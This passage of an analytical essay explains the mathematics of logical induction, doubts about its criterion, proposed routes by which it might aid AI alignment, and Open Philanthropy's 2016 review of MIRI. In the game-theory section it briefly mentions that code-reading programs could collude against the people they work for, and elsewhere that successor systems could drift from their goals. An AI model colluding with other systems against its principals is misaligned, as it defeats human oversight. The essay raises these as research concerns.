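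This trader may have to wait a very long time for its profits. Suppose the proof of φₙ appears on day 10^(n−1). A trader who buys φ₁₀ on day 10 collects its profit on day one billion. If it then buys that day's sentence, it collects again on a day whose number has a billion digits. Garrabrant and colleagues say that a cleverer trader could profit faster, but the definition of exploitation has no deadline, so the slow trader is enough for the proof. The theorem can therefore cover proofs of any length, but it does not give a day by which the prices must be accurate. In the paper, learning something "in a timely manner" means that for any margin of error, the price of φₙ on day n stays within that margin of its correct value from some day onwards. That day can be arbitrarily late, and as the previous section explained, no computable rule can bound how long the price of each theorem takes to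 converge.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about the price of a single sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture, on any particular day, because it applies to sequences of sentences. A single sentence matters only as a member of the sequences that contain it.

In one such sequence, the nth sentence is "no proof of a contradiction from the axioms of Peano arithmetic has f(n) symbols or fewer", where f is any computable function, however fast it grows. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, each of these sentences can be proved by checking all the proofs up to that length, so their prices approach $1. But if the axioms are consistent, they can neither prove nor refute the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent", so its price settles strictly between $0 and $1.

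If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its price cannot converge to 0. A trader who starts with $1 could buy one share when the price is below 50 cents, another when it is below 25 cents, and so on, never spending more than $1 in total. Since the axioms don't refute the sentence, there is always a plausible world in which every share is worth $1. If the price converged to 0, the trader's greatest plausible net worth would therefore grow without limit, which the logical induction criterion rules out. A similar argument with a trader who sells shares shows that the price cannot converge to $1.

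### Digits that nobody can predict

Some sequences mix true and false sentences with no pattern that an efficient program can find. Theorem 4.4.2 covers these, and it needs a definition of "no pattern". Consider rules that give each day i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1. The rule must be efficiently computable and may depend continuously on the market prices, and the weights must add up to infinity. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is provable and 0 if it is refutable. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if, for every such rule, the weighted share of true sentences

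(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

approaches p. Roughly, no efficient way of picking out days finds a set on which the sentences are true more or less often than p. The theorem is that the price of φₙ on day n then approaches p.

Suppose p is 10% but the price keeps falling below 9 cents. A trader with one dollar can buy a small number of shares on such a day, in proportion to the money it has, and wait for the deductive process to settle the sentence before buying again. Buying only when the price is below 9 cents and no bets are open is a way of picking out days, so about 10% of the trader's purchases pay off. On average, it pays at most 9 cents for a share worth 10 cents. Because it stakes only a small fraction of its money each time, a run of losses cannot ruin it, and in the long run its money grows without limit. If the price is too high, a trader can sell in the same way. A permitted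 trader has to replace the sharp cutoff at 9 cents with a gradual one.

A program can compute the nth digit of pi in a number of steps polynomial in n. An efficient trader can therefore work out on day n whether that digit is a 7, so the price of that claim must eventually be close to $0 or $1. For this reason, the paper's example uses digit number Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out Ack(4, 4) in full. If no efficient rule predicts these digits, the price of "digit number Ack(n, n) is a 7" on day n approaches 10 cents as n grows. The theorem does not prove that condition, which is a conjecture about pi.

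For prices to match the frequency of true sentences, that frequency also has to converge, and it may not. Garrabrant and colleagues describe groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, in which all the sentences of a group are true or all are false, depending on whether a far-off digit of pi is even. Someone who cannot predict the digit should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But the tenth group contains a billion sentences, so when it ends, at least 90% of all the sentences so far will be true, or at least 90% will be false, and a reasoner who gave the right probabilities will look badly calibrated. The paper's calibration theorem allows for this. If the price is repeatedly near 80 cents and the frequency of truth on those days converges, it converges to about 80%. If the frequency keeps swinging, the theorem guarantees only that it returns close to 80% infinitely often.

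### Trust in later beliefs

A person working on a hard problem usually expects to understand it better next week. Theorem 4.12.4 is a version of this for logical inductors. Roughly, it is

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where the vertical bar means "supposing that" and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that vanishes as the days go by". Even if the market thinks φ unlikely today, on the supposition that φ will later cost more than 95 cents it gives φ a probability of at least about 95%.

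For example, a trader could profit from two contracts if this failed. The first pays $1 if φ is true and its price is above 90 cents on some later day. The second pays $1 if the price of φ is above 90 cents that day, whether or not φ is true. Suppose the contracts cost 30 and 50 cents today. These prices imply a probability of only 60% for φ if its later price is above 90 cents. The trader buys one of the first contract for 30 cents and sells 0.9 of the second for 45 cents, which leaves it with 15 cents. If φ turns out to cost 90 cents or less, both contracts are worthless and the trader keeps the money. If φ costs more, the trader owes 90 cents on the second contract. It raises at least that much by selling a share of φ, and if φ is true, the first contract pays the $1 it owes on that share. The trader gains at least 15 cents in either case and can do the same with later sentences.

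The actual theorem replaces "more than p" with a gradual condition, whose weight is zero at a price of p and reaches its full value at a slightly higher price. Self-referential sentences make this necessary. Let φ be "this sentence will cost less than 50 cents on the later day". If φ costs 50 cents or more that day, it is false, so a logical inductor that supposes such a price should not give φ a probability of 50%. Under the gradual condition, a later price barely above 50 cents has almost no weight, and the theorem holds. As in the existence proof, continuity keeps the self-reference from causing a contradiction.

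Since the 1930s, logicians have known that formal proof systems cannot have strong forms of trust in their own reasoning. Logical inductors can have a weaker form because they deal in probabilities. A companion theorem is that today's price of φ approximately equals today's expectation of its later price, so a logical inductor doesn't keep expecting the price to rise.

### Seventeen requirements

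Garrabrant and colleagues compare logical inductors with the seventeen requirements they collected from earlier writers. The table gives each requirement in brief.

| | A good reasoner should … | Logical inductors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | use a computable method | meet it |
| 2 | have consistent beliefs in the limit | meet it |
| 3 | roughly respect logical relations before proving either side | meet it |
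| 4 | go by the frequency of similar claims when nothing better is known | meet it |
| 5 | be well calibrated | meet it |
| 6 | avoid certainty without proof | meet it |
| 7 | give some probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list | meet it |
| 8 | given unlimited time, predict observations about as well as any computable method | meet it |
| 9 | have conditional probabilities that roughly obey Bayes' theorem | meet it |
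| 10 | know what it believes | meet it |
| 11 | expect its later beliefs to be more accurate | meet it |
| 12 | be safe from Dutch books in practice | meet it |
| 13 | approach certainty about a general claim as it sees all the instances | cannot meet it |
| 14 | run efficiently | fail |
| 15 | concentrate on claims that matter for a decision and waste no effort | fail |
| 16 | answer sensibly when asked to suppose something impossible | unclear |
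| 17 | count old evidence in favour of a new theory that explains it | unclear |

"Logical Induction" presents an algorithm designed to meet only requirements 1 and 12, and proves that versions of 2 to 11 follow. The paper takes this as evidence that its criterion captures part of what good reasoning about logic is, much as the case for Bayesian probability is stronger because so much follows from the ban on Dutch books. This is fairly good evidence, because a definition built to satisfy one intuition would not normally satisfy ten others. But the proofs rely on choices about how to make each intuition precise, and the paper acknowledges that readers may disagree about whether a requirement is met if it holds only in the limit or with errors that vanish slowly.

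Requirement 13 conflicts with the others. Suppose Goldbach's conjecture is true but the axioms can't prove it. Requirement 13 would have someone approach certainty as they see the conjecture hold for more and more even numbers, but requirement 6 rules out certainty without a proof. Logical inductors satisfy requirement 6, so the price of the conjecture would settle below $1 even though the price of each instance approached $1. The paper cites Will Sawin and Demski's more general result that no computable process can approach beliefs that meet requirements 6 and 13 and a very weak form of 2.

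The philosopher David Corfield illustrated requirement 17 in the discussion below Yuan's article. In his example, you have derived a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure of it. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, your formula gives the area of a flat ring, which you already knew but hadn't connected to the formula. If you think there was a 10% chance of the formula being wrong and still passing this test, your confidence should rise to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%. An ordinary Bayesian would have seen the connection from the start, so its confidence would not rise. A reasoner with logical uncertainty can make the discovery, but the paper leaves open whether logical inductors handle such cases well in general.

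Requirement 16 is about questions like "What would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false?" Mathematicians can give informative answers even though the theorem is true. Logical inductors have well-behaved conditional probabilities when the supposition is consistent with the axioms, but the supposition that Fermat's last theorem is false is inconsistent with them.

### Checking the proofs

People who say that logical induction "works" may mean that its theorems follow from the definitions and axioms (correctness), that its criterion captures what people informally mean by reasoning well under logical uncertainty (adequacy), or that it helps to align advanced AI (relevance). The theorems can be correct even if the criterion is inadequate, and even an adequate criterion might not make any AI system safer.

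Correctness is the easiest of these to settle, but acceptance by the TARK conference is only weak evidence that every proof is right. The TARK version omits the proofs, so a referee who wanted to check them had to turn to the full paper, where the selected proofs take up about ten pages and the appendices roughly fifty more.

Outside mathematicians, including Terence Tao, John Baez and Mike Shulman, commented on Yuan's article soon after the result appeared. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, who co-wrote the paper, replied. Nobody in the discussion reported finding an error or having checked a proof. Most of the comments were about what the criterion leaves out and how it relates to other ideas.

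The better reason for confidence is that the existence proof is short enough for a patient reader to follow every step. The paper does contain slips. For example, in the proof that the limiting prices are coherent, one line values a share of "φ or ψ" as if it were a share of "not both φ and ψ". The next line has the right expression, so the argument still holds.

A proof checker such as Lean, which verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language, would catch mistakes of this kind. It would also check the long appendices as carefully as the main theorem. But it would show only that the theorems follow from the definitions entered into it. A person would still have to check that those definitions match the paper's and judge whether the paper's definitions are the right ones.

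Theorem 4.6.1 states that if two markets have different prices on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a logical inductor in which someone sets all the prices on day 23 to 0. It is still a logical inductor, and it would be one even if someone had ruined the prices on the first billion days as well. A proof checker would accept this theorem as readily as the others. The theorem is a problem only for someone who hoped to infer something about a reasoner's beliefs on a given day from the fact that it meets the logical induction criterion.

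### Whether the criterion is the right one

It also follows that an efficient trader can exploit a market that uses the limiting prices, P∞, from the first day and never changes them. This is true even though those prices are perfectly coherent and every theorem costs $1.

To see how, suppose the language can describe an endless row of coins whose outcomes the axioms don't settle. The first k coins can land in 2^k patterns, and the prices of these patterns add up to $1, so at least one costs no more than 2^(−k) dollars. A trader with one dollar goes through the patterns of one coin, then two, then three, at one pattern a day. Each day it sells yesterday's shares for exactly what it paid, because the prices never change, and puts the whole dollar on the next pattern. When it reaches the cheapest pattern of ten coins, it owns at least 1,024 shares, and there is a plausible world in which each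 is worth $1. With twenty coins it owns more than a million. The trader exploits the market because it never risks more than its dollar and its possible gains have no limit. If prices were still moving, it could not count on getting its dollar back each day.

So the beliefs that a logical inductor approaches fail the criterion that the inductor itself satisfies. This might mean that the criterion is wrong, since learning should lead towards a state that counts as rational. The trader in this example never collects a large sum. It only holds, for one day at a time, what amounts to a lottery ticket that no proof can show to be a losing one. The definition of exploitation counts such tickets as winnings, and it is reasonable to doubt that it should.

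Demski has considered a weaker criterion that unchanging prices can meet. He has also argued that the published criterion should have been stricter in another respect. It applies to one deductive process at a time, so an algorithm could meet it by having the answers for that process built in instead of learning them. A universal version would require the same algorithm to succeed with every deductive process, as the paper's algorithm does. According to Demski, the weak and original criteria admit the same algorithms once universality is required, and he credits most of the proof to Sam Eisenstat. If so, the choice between the two criteria makes little difference. But he described the work as unpublished and was recalling it from memory, possibly without some technical assumptions, so this defence of the criterion is less well checked than the paper's theorems.

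Corfield instead asked what gives mathematicians good reasons to believe a conjecture, and thought analogy was a large part of the answer. Experts had no settled view of the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes, until William Thurston included it in a much broader conjecture and found evidence for other parts of the broader one. Most of them then came to believe both. Corfield expected logical induction to explain little about such judgements, partly because it fails requirement 15.

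Benson-Tilsen replied that a logical inductor does learn from some analogies. If an efficient program can list two sequences of sentences that tend to be true or false together, the prices of one will come to reflect the prices of the other. More generally, if mathematicians' hunches come from a procedure that runs in polynomial time, some trader can bet on those hunches, and the prices must eventually become at least as accurate. Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies consist of two matching lists. Yuan thought that how people use analogy was probably a question for cognitive science, and that the paper was about how an ideal reasoner with limited computing power should think. Benson-Tilsen's argument shows that the criterion covers every efficient source of insight, but it doesn't explain how any such source works, and the prices may again take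 a very long time to become as accurate.

Researchers also disagree about what probabilities over mathematics should track, and *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) makes the options clearer. The paper starts from two demands that Hilary Putnam made of any formal theory of inductive reasoning. The theory's language should be rich enough to express scientific hypotheses, and its probabilities should be accessible, ideally computable. A well-known framework by Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir interprets arithmetic as being about the ordinary whole numbers. It also requires the probability of "every number has property F" to be the limit, as n grows, of the probability that the first n numbers all have it, which is similar to requirement 13.

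Mercier and colleagues show that no formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, so no program can compute them. The proof is short. In this framework, a sentence of pure arithmetic has probability 1 exactly when it is true, so a formula that defined the probabilities would also define truth in arithmetic, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. When Mercier and colleagues base the probabilities on what is provable instead of what is true, formulas of arithmetic can define them, but programs still cannot compute them.

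In the limit, a logical inductor's prices give probability 1 to the provable sentences and to nothing else. No program can compute these limiting prices exactly, but a program can compute each day's prices, which approach the limit and may be incoherent along the way. People can agree that all the proofs are correct and still disagree about whether this is adequate. Someone who thinks a good reasoner should become certain of every true generalisation will find it inadequate, but anyone who thinks beliefs should be computable at every stage has to accept something like it.

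## What it would mean for the result to advance alignment

Defenders of logical induction have described at least five ways it could help align advanced AI. Each is a chain of steps, and some chains are much easier to test than others.

### The world without the theorem

Garrabrant thought of logical induction on his walk to work, according to a colleague in a public question session that MIRI (2016) held a month after the paper came out. Imagine a history in which he thought about something else that day. The result is relevant to alignment if advanced AI is more likely to be aligned in the actual history than in the imagined one:

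relevance = Pr(aligned, with the result) − Pr(aligned, without the result).

The difference could be negative, if the theory mostly helps people to build capable systems sooner and does little to align them.

In the imagined history, somebody else may still prove the theorem later. Critch wrote in the 2016 slides by Garrabrant and colleagues that he had not expected a solution of this kind for at least a decade. If his guess was right, the result arrived about ten years early, and its relevance depends on what those years made possible. If researchers would also have reached the same safety technique from another starting point, the theorem matters little, even if the technique's inventors began by reading *Logical Induction*.

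Interest in the result is much easier to find than evidence that it is relevant to alignment. Critch presented the work of Garrabrant and colleagues at a conference in San Francisco in 2016 under the title "Logical induction — progress in AI alignment". In 2018 Adrià Garriga Alonso gave a seminar in Cambridge on the logical induction algorithm and its "implications for solving the value alignment problem". These talks show that people thought the connection was worth discussing, but they are weak evidence of relevance. Citations are weak evidence too, because a paper can cite a theorem as background when its own argument would stand without it.

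Practical use is also separate from relevance to alignment. Garrabrant and colleagues say that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use", but a theorem that nobody turns into software can still be relevant, for example by showing that something researchers had given up on is possible. Conversely, a fast program for guessing which conjectures are true could be very useful to mathematicians without making any AI system safer.

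In the question session, Soares called logical induction "serious progress on two (maybe three) of the big open problems". A year earlier he had named five: reasoning well under logical uncertainty in the long run, choosing the best action given a model of the world, learning about an environment from inside it, working out what a goal refers to in a realistic model of the world, and reasoning about smarter reasoners. He said then that he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. But such progress helps alignment only if these are the right problems to solve. In the same question session, Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, distinguished whether MIRI is working on the right problems from whether it is solving them.

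### An ideal for practical systems to approximate

Garrabrant and colleagues expect any practical AI system that reasons about programs, or about itself, to use shortcuts. They believe scientists will find it easier to make such a system reliable if they can relate the shortcuts to an algorithm known to behave well in principle. The argument has five steps.

1. Logical induction describes how to reason about unproved claims when computing time is no object.
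2. Engineers find a fast method that approximates it.
3. They can tell how far the fast method falls short, and so which guarantees it keeps.
4. Advanced AI systems use such a method, or behave enough like it for the same analysis to apply.
5. The analysis reveals a fault that ordinary testing would have missed.

The paper's model for this is the variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network that Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced in 2013. The network learns to describe data, such as photographs of faces, with a few hidden variables. Bayes' theorem defines the ideal guess about the hidden variables behind a given photograph, but calculating that guess usually takes far too long, so the network learns a cheaper one. For each photograph x,

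log Pr(x) = (the quantity that training increases) + (the gap between the cheap guess and the ideal one),

where the gap has an exact definition and is never negative. Engineers therefore know what the cheap guess is an approximation to, and what the approximation costs.

Logical induction has no equation of this kind, which makes step 3 the weakest. The criterion allows any prices over a finite period, so it does not define how close a program is to being a logical inductor after a given number of days. Someone would first have to invent a standard for finite periods, then show that a fast program meets it.

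Step 2 is easier to test, and Garrabrant and colleagues describe how. They suggest choosing a limited subject and a collection of simple traders whose strategies take constant or linear time to compute. A standard method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess by many small adjustments, would then find prices at which the traders would trade very little. In 2016 they described whether those prices respect logical patterns as an untested empirical question. A fair test would compare the market with an ordinary neural network that has the same data and computing time. It would support step 2 if the market did clearly better at, say, giving contradictory claims probabilities that add up to no more than 1, and it would count against step 2 if several competent teams tried and failed. A small group could run this experiment without waiting for advanced AI. Step 4 could take much longer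 to settle because it depends on which methods AI developers choose.

### Solomonoff induction as a precedent

The paper's main argument that an impractical algorithm can be useful is a historical comparison. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff published a theory of how to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s. The predictor considers every program that might be producing the sequence and gives a program of n bits about 2^(−n) votes. It drops programs whose output doesn't match the data and predicts the bit that gets the most votes from the remaining programs.

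If a 100-bit program produces the sequence, this method makes at most about 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is. All the programs together start with no more than one vote. Whenever the method makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining votes were for the wrong bit, and those votes are removed. The correct program keeps its 2^(−100) votes, so the total can halve only about 100 times. No computer can run the method, because no algorithm can tell which programs will eventually produce another bit.

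Garrabrant and colleagues argue that the theory was useful anyway. They describe its basic idea as consulting many experts, rewarding the accurate ones and penalising the complicated ones, which they say is now commonplace in statistics and machine learning. Their evidence is the success of ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of many models, and they cite two reviews from 1999 and 2000. They hope logical induction will provide a similar recipe for claims about logic.

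But an idea can be commonplace without having come from Solomonoff. Bagging, a popular ensemble method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains many copies of a model on random samples of the data and averages their predictions with equal weight and no penalty for complexity. Boosting, another popular method, grew out of a question Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked in the late 1980s about whether many barely accurate predictors could be combined into a very accurate one. In 1957, seven years before Solomonoff's papers, James Hannan published a method for doing nearly as well as the best of several fixed strategies.

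A better example is the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen proposed in 1978. Under this principle, statisticians prefer the model that allows the shortest description of the data, counting the description of the model itself. Rissanen drew on the theory of algorithmic complexity that Solomonoff helped found, so the theory did influence his work. However, Andrei Kolmogorov had independently arrived at the same notion of complexity by 1965. Without Solomonoff's papers, Rissanen might have had what he needed only a year or so later. The theory may have contributed a good deal to machine learning even if Solomonoff's discovery of it made little difference.

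The precedent supports the claim that an algorithm nobody can run may give later researchers a useful way to think, though they may have to wait for it. Rissanen's principle came 14 years after Solomonoff's papers, and the reviews of ensemble methods came about 35 years after them. The same intervals for logical induction would end in 2030 and about 2051. If advanced AI arrives within a few years, the longer interval will be too long. These were also contributions to machine learning in general, so the precedent doesn't show whether an idea that improves predictions also makes AI systems safer.

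### Replacing the omniscient reasoner

Theorems in economics and game theory usually assume that everyone is logically omniscient. The slides by Garrabrant and colleagues list about ten results that depend on this assumption, including Nash equilibrium, Coase's theorem on bargaining, and the revenue equivalence theorem for auctions. The paper suggests that logical inductors can already serve as a "drop-in replacement" for the omniscient reasoners in such theories. If AI systems are going to bargain and compete with each other, a theory of reasoners with limited computing time might help people predict the outcomes and design better rules.

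Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives a recent version of this argument. It starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In Levine's version, the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove, from the axioms of Peano arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's decision depends on what it can prove about the other's.

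The reason is Löb's theorem. If Peano arithmetic proves "if φ is provable, then φ is true", then it proves φ. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. Peano arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves φ, and the FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

FairBot either finds a proof that its opponent cooperates or it doesn't. An agent facing an unfamiliar program may have to act before it can prove anything. Levine points out that logical induction would let the agent use the market price of "my opponent cooperates" as a degree of confidence.

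The weak point is that the agent acts on the price of a single sentence on a single day, which the criterion doesn't constrain. A long series of similar games would help, because the theorems apply to sequences, but a second difficulty would remain. Suppose two copies of a program each cooperate if the price of "the other copy cooperates" is above 90 cents. A price of $1 is correct, because both copies then cooperate, but a price of $0 is also correct, because both then defect. No trader can profit by correcting a price that is already right, so the criterion seems to leave open whether the two programs cooperate. For FairBots, Löb's theorem shows that they do.

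Safety also calls for theorems about what a system cannot do, and logical induction does not provide them. The criterion implies that a logical inductor eventually does at least as well as any efficient trader. But someone who wants to know whether an AI system could find a loophole in a contract within a week needs an upper limit on its abilities. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticizes the theory for setting no upper bounds on a reasoner's capabilities and giving no useful estimates of how much computation a task will require. It presents both gaps as room for improvement, and adds that if a theory of limited reasoners could predict the outcome of a machine learning experiment, there would be no need to run the experiment.

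Someone could test this directly, without waiting for advanced AI, by deriving a prediction about how a group of programs will bargain and then running the programs. It would be a good sign if predictions from theorems about logical inductors were more accurate than predictions from theorems about omniscient players.

Even if a test succeeded, we would still have to ask whether designers could have done as well without logical induction. Levine describes a rival approach in which a program simulates its opponent and copies what the simulation does. The program acts without simulating just often enough to keep two such programs from simulating each other forever. If that works well enough, designers may not need prices for unproved sentences. Levine also warns that programs able to read each other's code could collude against the people they work for. A better theory of cooperation between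 programs might help designers prevent such collusion, but it might also make collusion easier.

### Trusting a successor

A logical inductor can trust its own later beliefs without paradox. The hope is that someone will extend this self-trust theorem to an AI system's trust in its successor, and that designers will then use the extended theory to build systems that stay aligned as they improve themselves.

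The extension is the step in this chain most likely to fail. The theorem is about later prices in the same market, whereas a successor may be a different program with a different way of forming beliefs. The theorem also covers only beliefs. A system may have excellent reasons to trust its successor's forecasts but no reason to trust how the successor will act on them, and those actions are what matter for alignment. Garrabrant and colleagues are fairly cautious here. They present self-trust mainly as a topic for research on the foundations of mathematics, and say that the subtle form their theorem describes deserves its own paper.

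Mathematicians could prove a theorem about trust in a different program at any time, and others could check the proof. Finding out whether real systems need the theorem is harder. Someone would have to observe AI systems making important design decisions about their successors and see whether the ones built without such a theory drift from their original goals.

### Supposing what one will not do

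Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2015 that a theory of decisions must answer questions about contradictory situations. A deterministic program that will choose option A still has to consider what would happen if it chose option B. But given its code, the statement "this program chooses B" is logically false, and anything follows from a logical falsehood.

Mathematicians can say what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that in 1993, mathematicians would have said that its falsehood implied the existence of non-modular elliptic curves, which experts suspected did not exist. A logical inductor might give similarly helpful answers, since its prices have to allow for a falsehood until the deductive process rules it out. If those answers were reasonable, a program could use them to compare its options, and designers could rely on its choices.

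But in 2017 Garrabrant and colleagues still called it unclear whether they are. That year Garrabrant described serious difficulties in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, a post cited in *Embedded Agency* (2019). One of them arises even when an agent that wants as much money as possible has only to choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill.

Suppose the market gives a probability of 0.1% to the agent's taking the ten, and 0.01% to its taking the ten and ending up with ten dollars. Dividing the second by the first gives a 10% chance of getting ten dollars if it takes the ten. The agent therefore expects only $1 from taking the ten, and takes the five. The prices are off by less than a tenth of a cent. A trader who spots the error can earn only that much per share, and may have almost a dollar per share at risk until the deductive process settles the claim.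 On later days both prices can shrink towards zero while their ratio stays at 10%. The errors in the prices vanish, as the theorems require, but the agent never takes the ten and so never learns how much it would get by doing so. Whether this happens can depend on the arbitrary order in which the algorithm lists its traders.

An obvious fix is to make the agent occasionally take the option it thinks is worse, so that the market can learn from the result. This is fine when the choice is between banknotes, but it is a poor rule for a powerful AI system, because its designers would not want it to take a disastrous action to learn how bad the consequences are.

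A proof that some agent based on logical induction chooses well in a broad class of problems would be good evidence for this chain, and a proof that no such agent can would be good evidence against it. With either proof, people would still have to agree on which answers to a contradictory supposition are right, and on whether real AI systems make bad decisions because they lack a theory of such suppositions.

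### Removing confusion

The broadest claim for logical induction, which does not depend on any particular use, is that it is a candidate theory of good reasoning with limited computing time. In the slides by Garrabrant and colleagues, Critch wrote that people tend to imagine very capable future AI systems as "good at stuff". Some of this can be made precise. A system that is good at choosing actions should roughly obey the theory of rational choice, and one that is good at learning from evidence should roughly obey probability theory. For a system that is good at reasoning with limited computing time, the slide has question marks in place of a theory. Critch (2017), in *Agent Foundations*, has a similar table that pairs vague aims such as "handling uncertainty well" with precise theories such as Bayesian updating.

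Logical induction has already removed some confusion. According to the slides, researchers learned that a reasoner can be safe from exploitation without having the rules of logic built in, because it can learn to imitate them. They also learned that it needs to be well calibrated only on bets that settle fairly quickly. Critch also concluded that the same approach might work on other problems that seemed out of reach, such as decision theory.

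For logical induction to advance alignment, clearer concepts must lead researchers to a danger they would otherwise have missed, and AI developers must hear about it in time. The weakest step is the one from clearer concepts to safer systems, because the argument doesn't include a specific danger. This is partly deliberate, since basic research is supposed to uncover things nobody foresaw, but it means that no experiment today could refute the argument. Evidence for the argument would be a safety technique whose inventors could show how they arrived at it from logical induction, together with good reason to think nobody would have found it otherwise. That evidence could appear before advanced AI does, but the technique's usefulness might become clear only afterwards.

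### Four meanings of "nobody can check"

Someone who says that nobody can check whether logical induction helps alignment may mean that no observation could settle the question. They may also mean that the check has to wait for advanced AI, that it would take years, or that people could see all the evidence and still disagree.

Even in principle, nobody can measure the exact difference that Garrabrant's idea made, because nobody can observe a history in which he thought about something else on his walk. The same is true of every claim about causes in history, but historians still find good evidence about individual steps. By contrast, no finite record of an AI system's probabilities could confirm or refute a claim that they satisfy the logical induction criterion, because the criterion concerns only their long-run behavior. An engineer who made that claim would have to prove it from the system's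 code, or claim something more modest.

"Slow" is the right description for practical approximations and game theory. People can now build a market of simple traders or run a tournament between programs, and learn something from either within months. Finding out whether developers of advanced AI will adopt the results takes much longer and, judging by Solomonoff's theory, could take decades. The lack of a result may also mean only that few people have tried.

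The argument from self-trust depends most on systems that do not exist yet. Researchers can study weaker systems that modify themselves, but their findings will apply to stronger systems only if those systems fail in similar ways. Once a very capable system has produced a successor with different goals, it may be too late for researchers to use what they learn from the failure.

Disagreement is the main obstacle for contradictory suppositions and for removing confusion. Two people may accept every theorem about the agent with the banknotes and still disagree about what it should have believed about the bill it didn't take. They may also agree on the full history of a safety technique but disagree about how much credit a theorem deserves when the technique's inventors had read it.

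Soares described a dispute of this kind in MIRI's question session. He and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be to align AI systems without a correct, principled understanding of how they reason. He thought many of MIRI's disagreements with its critics came from mathematical intuitions that neither side could yet state clearly. When asked what would make him give up on MIRI, he said he would think its work less important if academia and industry turned out to be doing the same research anyway. He said he might also leave if he learned that its research path was "doomed, for one reason or another", but he did not say what would show this.

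## How reviewers, funders and later researchers judged its relevance

In 2016, while Garrabrant and his colleagues were writing up logical induction, MIRI's research was being considered for funding by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that counts risks from advanced AI among its main concerns. Its staff had talked with MIRI for years but still found the work hard to assess, partly because few people outside MIRI had the background to judge it. They asked MIRI for five of its best recent results and organised an unusually thorough review.

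### The review of 2016

All five results came from the agent foundations agenda. Four were about logical uncertainty, and one was about how software can reason about software like itself.

| Result | Outside reviewers | Inside reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| A way for a theorem prover to reason about its own proofs | 1 | 2 |
| A Bayesian account of approximation algorithms (unfinished draft) | 2 | 2 |
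| Inductive coherence | 2 | 2 |
| Learning from outcomes that arrive after unlimited delays | 2 | 2 |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | none | 2 |

Open Philanthropy reports eight outside reviewers (seven computer science professors and one graduate student), though its counts for the individual papers add up to seven. Four technical advisers, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, shared the internal reviews of the first four papers.

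Logical induction was among the five results, but no outside expert reviewed it. MIRI had no paper to send out and had asked for the result to stay confidential. MIRI's researchers presented the result in person to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, who each wrote a review. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains neither review.

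Outside experts reviewed the two papers that led to logical induction. According to Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, the paper on inductive coherence describes a reasoner whose probabilities respect logical relations between claims, and the paper on delayed outcomes describes one that learns from frequencies, such as those of the digits of pi. He adds that the obvious method for each task interfered with the other, and that attempts to combine them led to logical induction. He did not find either paper very compelling alone, and he had told Open Philanthropy that he counted them as one result.

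Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked the two groups of reviewers different questions, which roughly separated correctness and adequacy from relevance. He asked the outside reviewers whether the arguments were reasonable, how novel the results were, how hard they were to obtain, and how much they improved the understanding of topics such as reasoning with limited time. He did not ask them about AI risk. He asked the advisers how far the papers advanced MIRI's own agenda, whatever they thought of that agenda, and how much it would help with AI risk to do more work of this kind.

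Open Philanthropy reports that both groups found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was the paper on theorem provers, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. After talking to the advisers, Open Philanthropy's staff compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. This comparison became notorious among MIRI's supporters. It covers only part of MIRI's work, a sample that MIRI had weighted towards its newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request.

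The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to find. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to matter if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years. That possibility looks much more likely now than it did in 2016, so this part of their judgement counts for more today.

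Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after deciding against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years that would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. The staff called their low opinion of the agenda's usefulness particularly tentative, and noted that Christiano, who had thought about these topics for longer than the other advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. They also wanted the grant to recognise MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the alignment problem, and to compensate MIRI for the time spent on the review.

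### A gap in a proof and a gap between intuitions

One outside reviewer of the paper on delayed outcomes wrote that its proofs had several problems and that the validity of its results could not be established. The proof follows a series of predictions and treats each outcome as unpredictable given what came before. The reviewer pointed out that some quantities in the proof seemed to depend on the length of a randomly determined sequence. Anyone who knew those quantities might therefore learn something about later outcomes, which would make it invalid to treat those outcomes as unpredictable.

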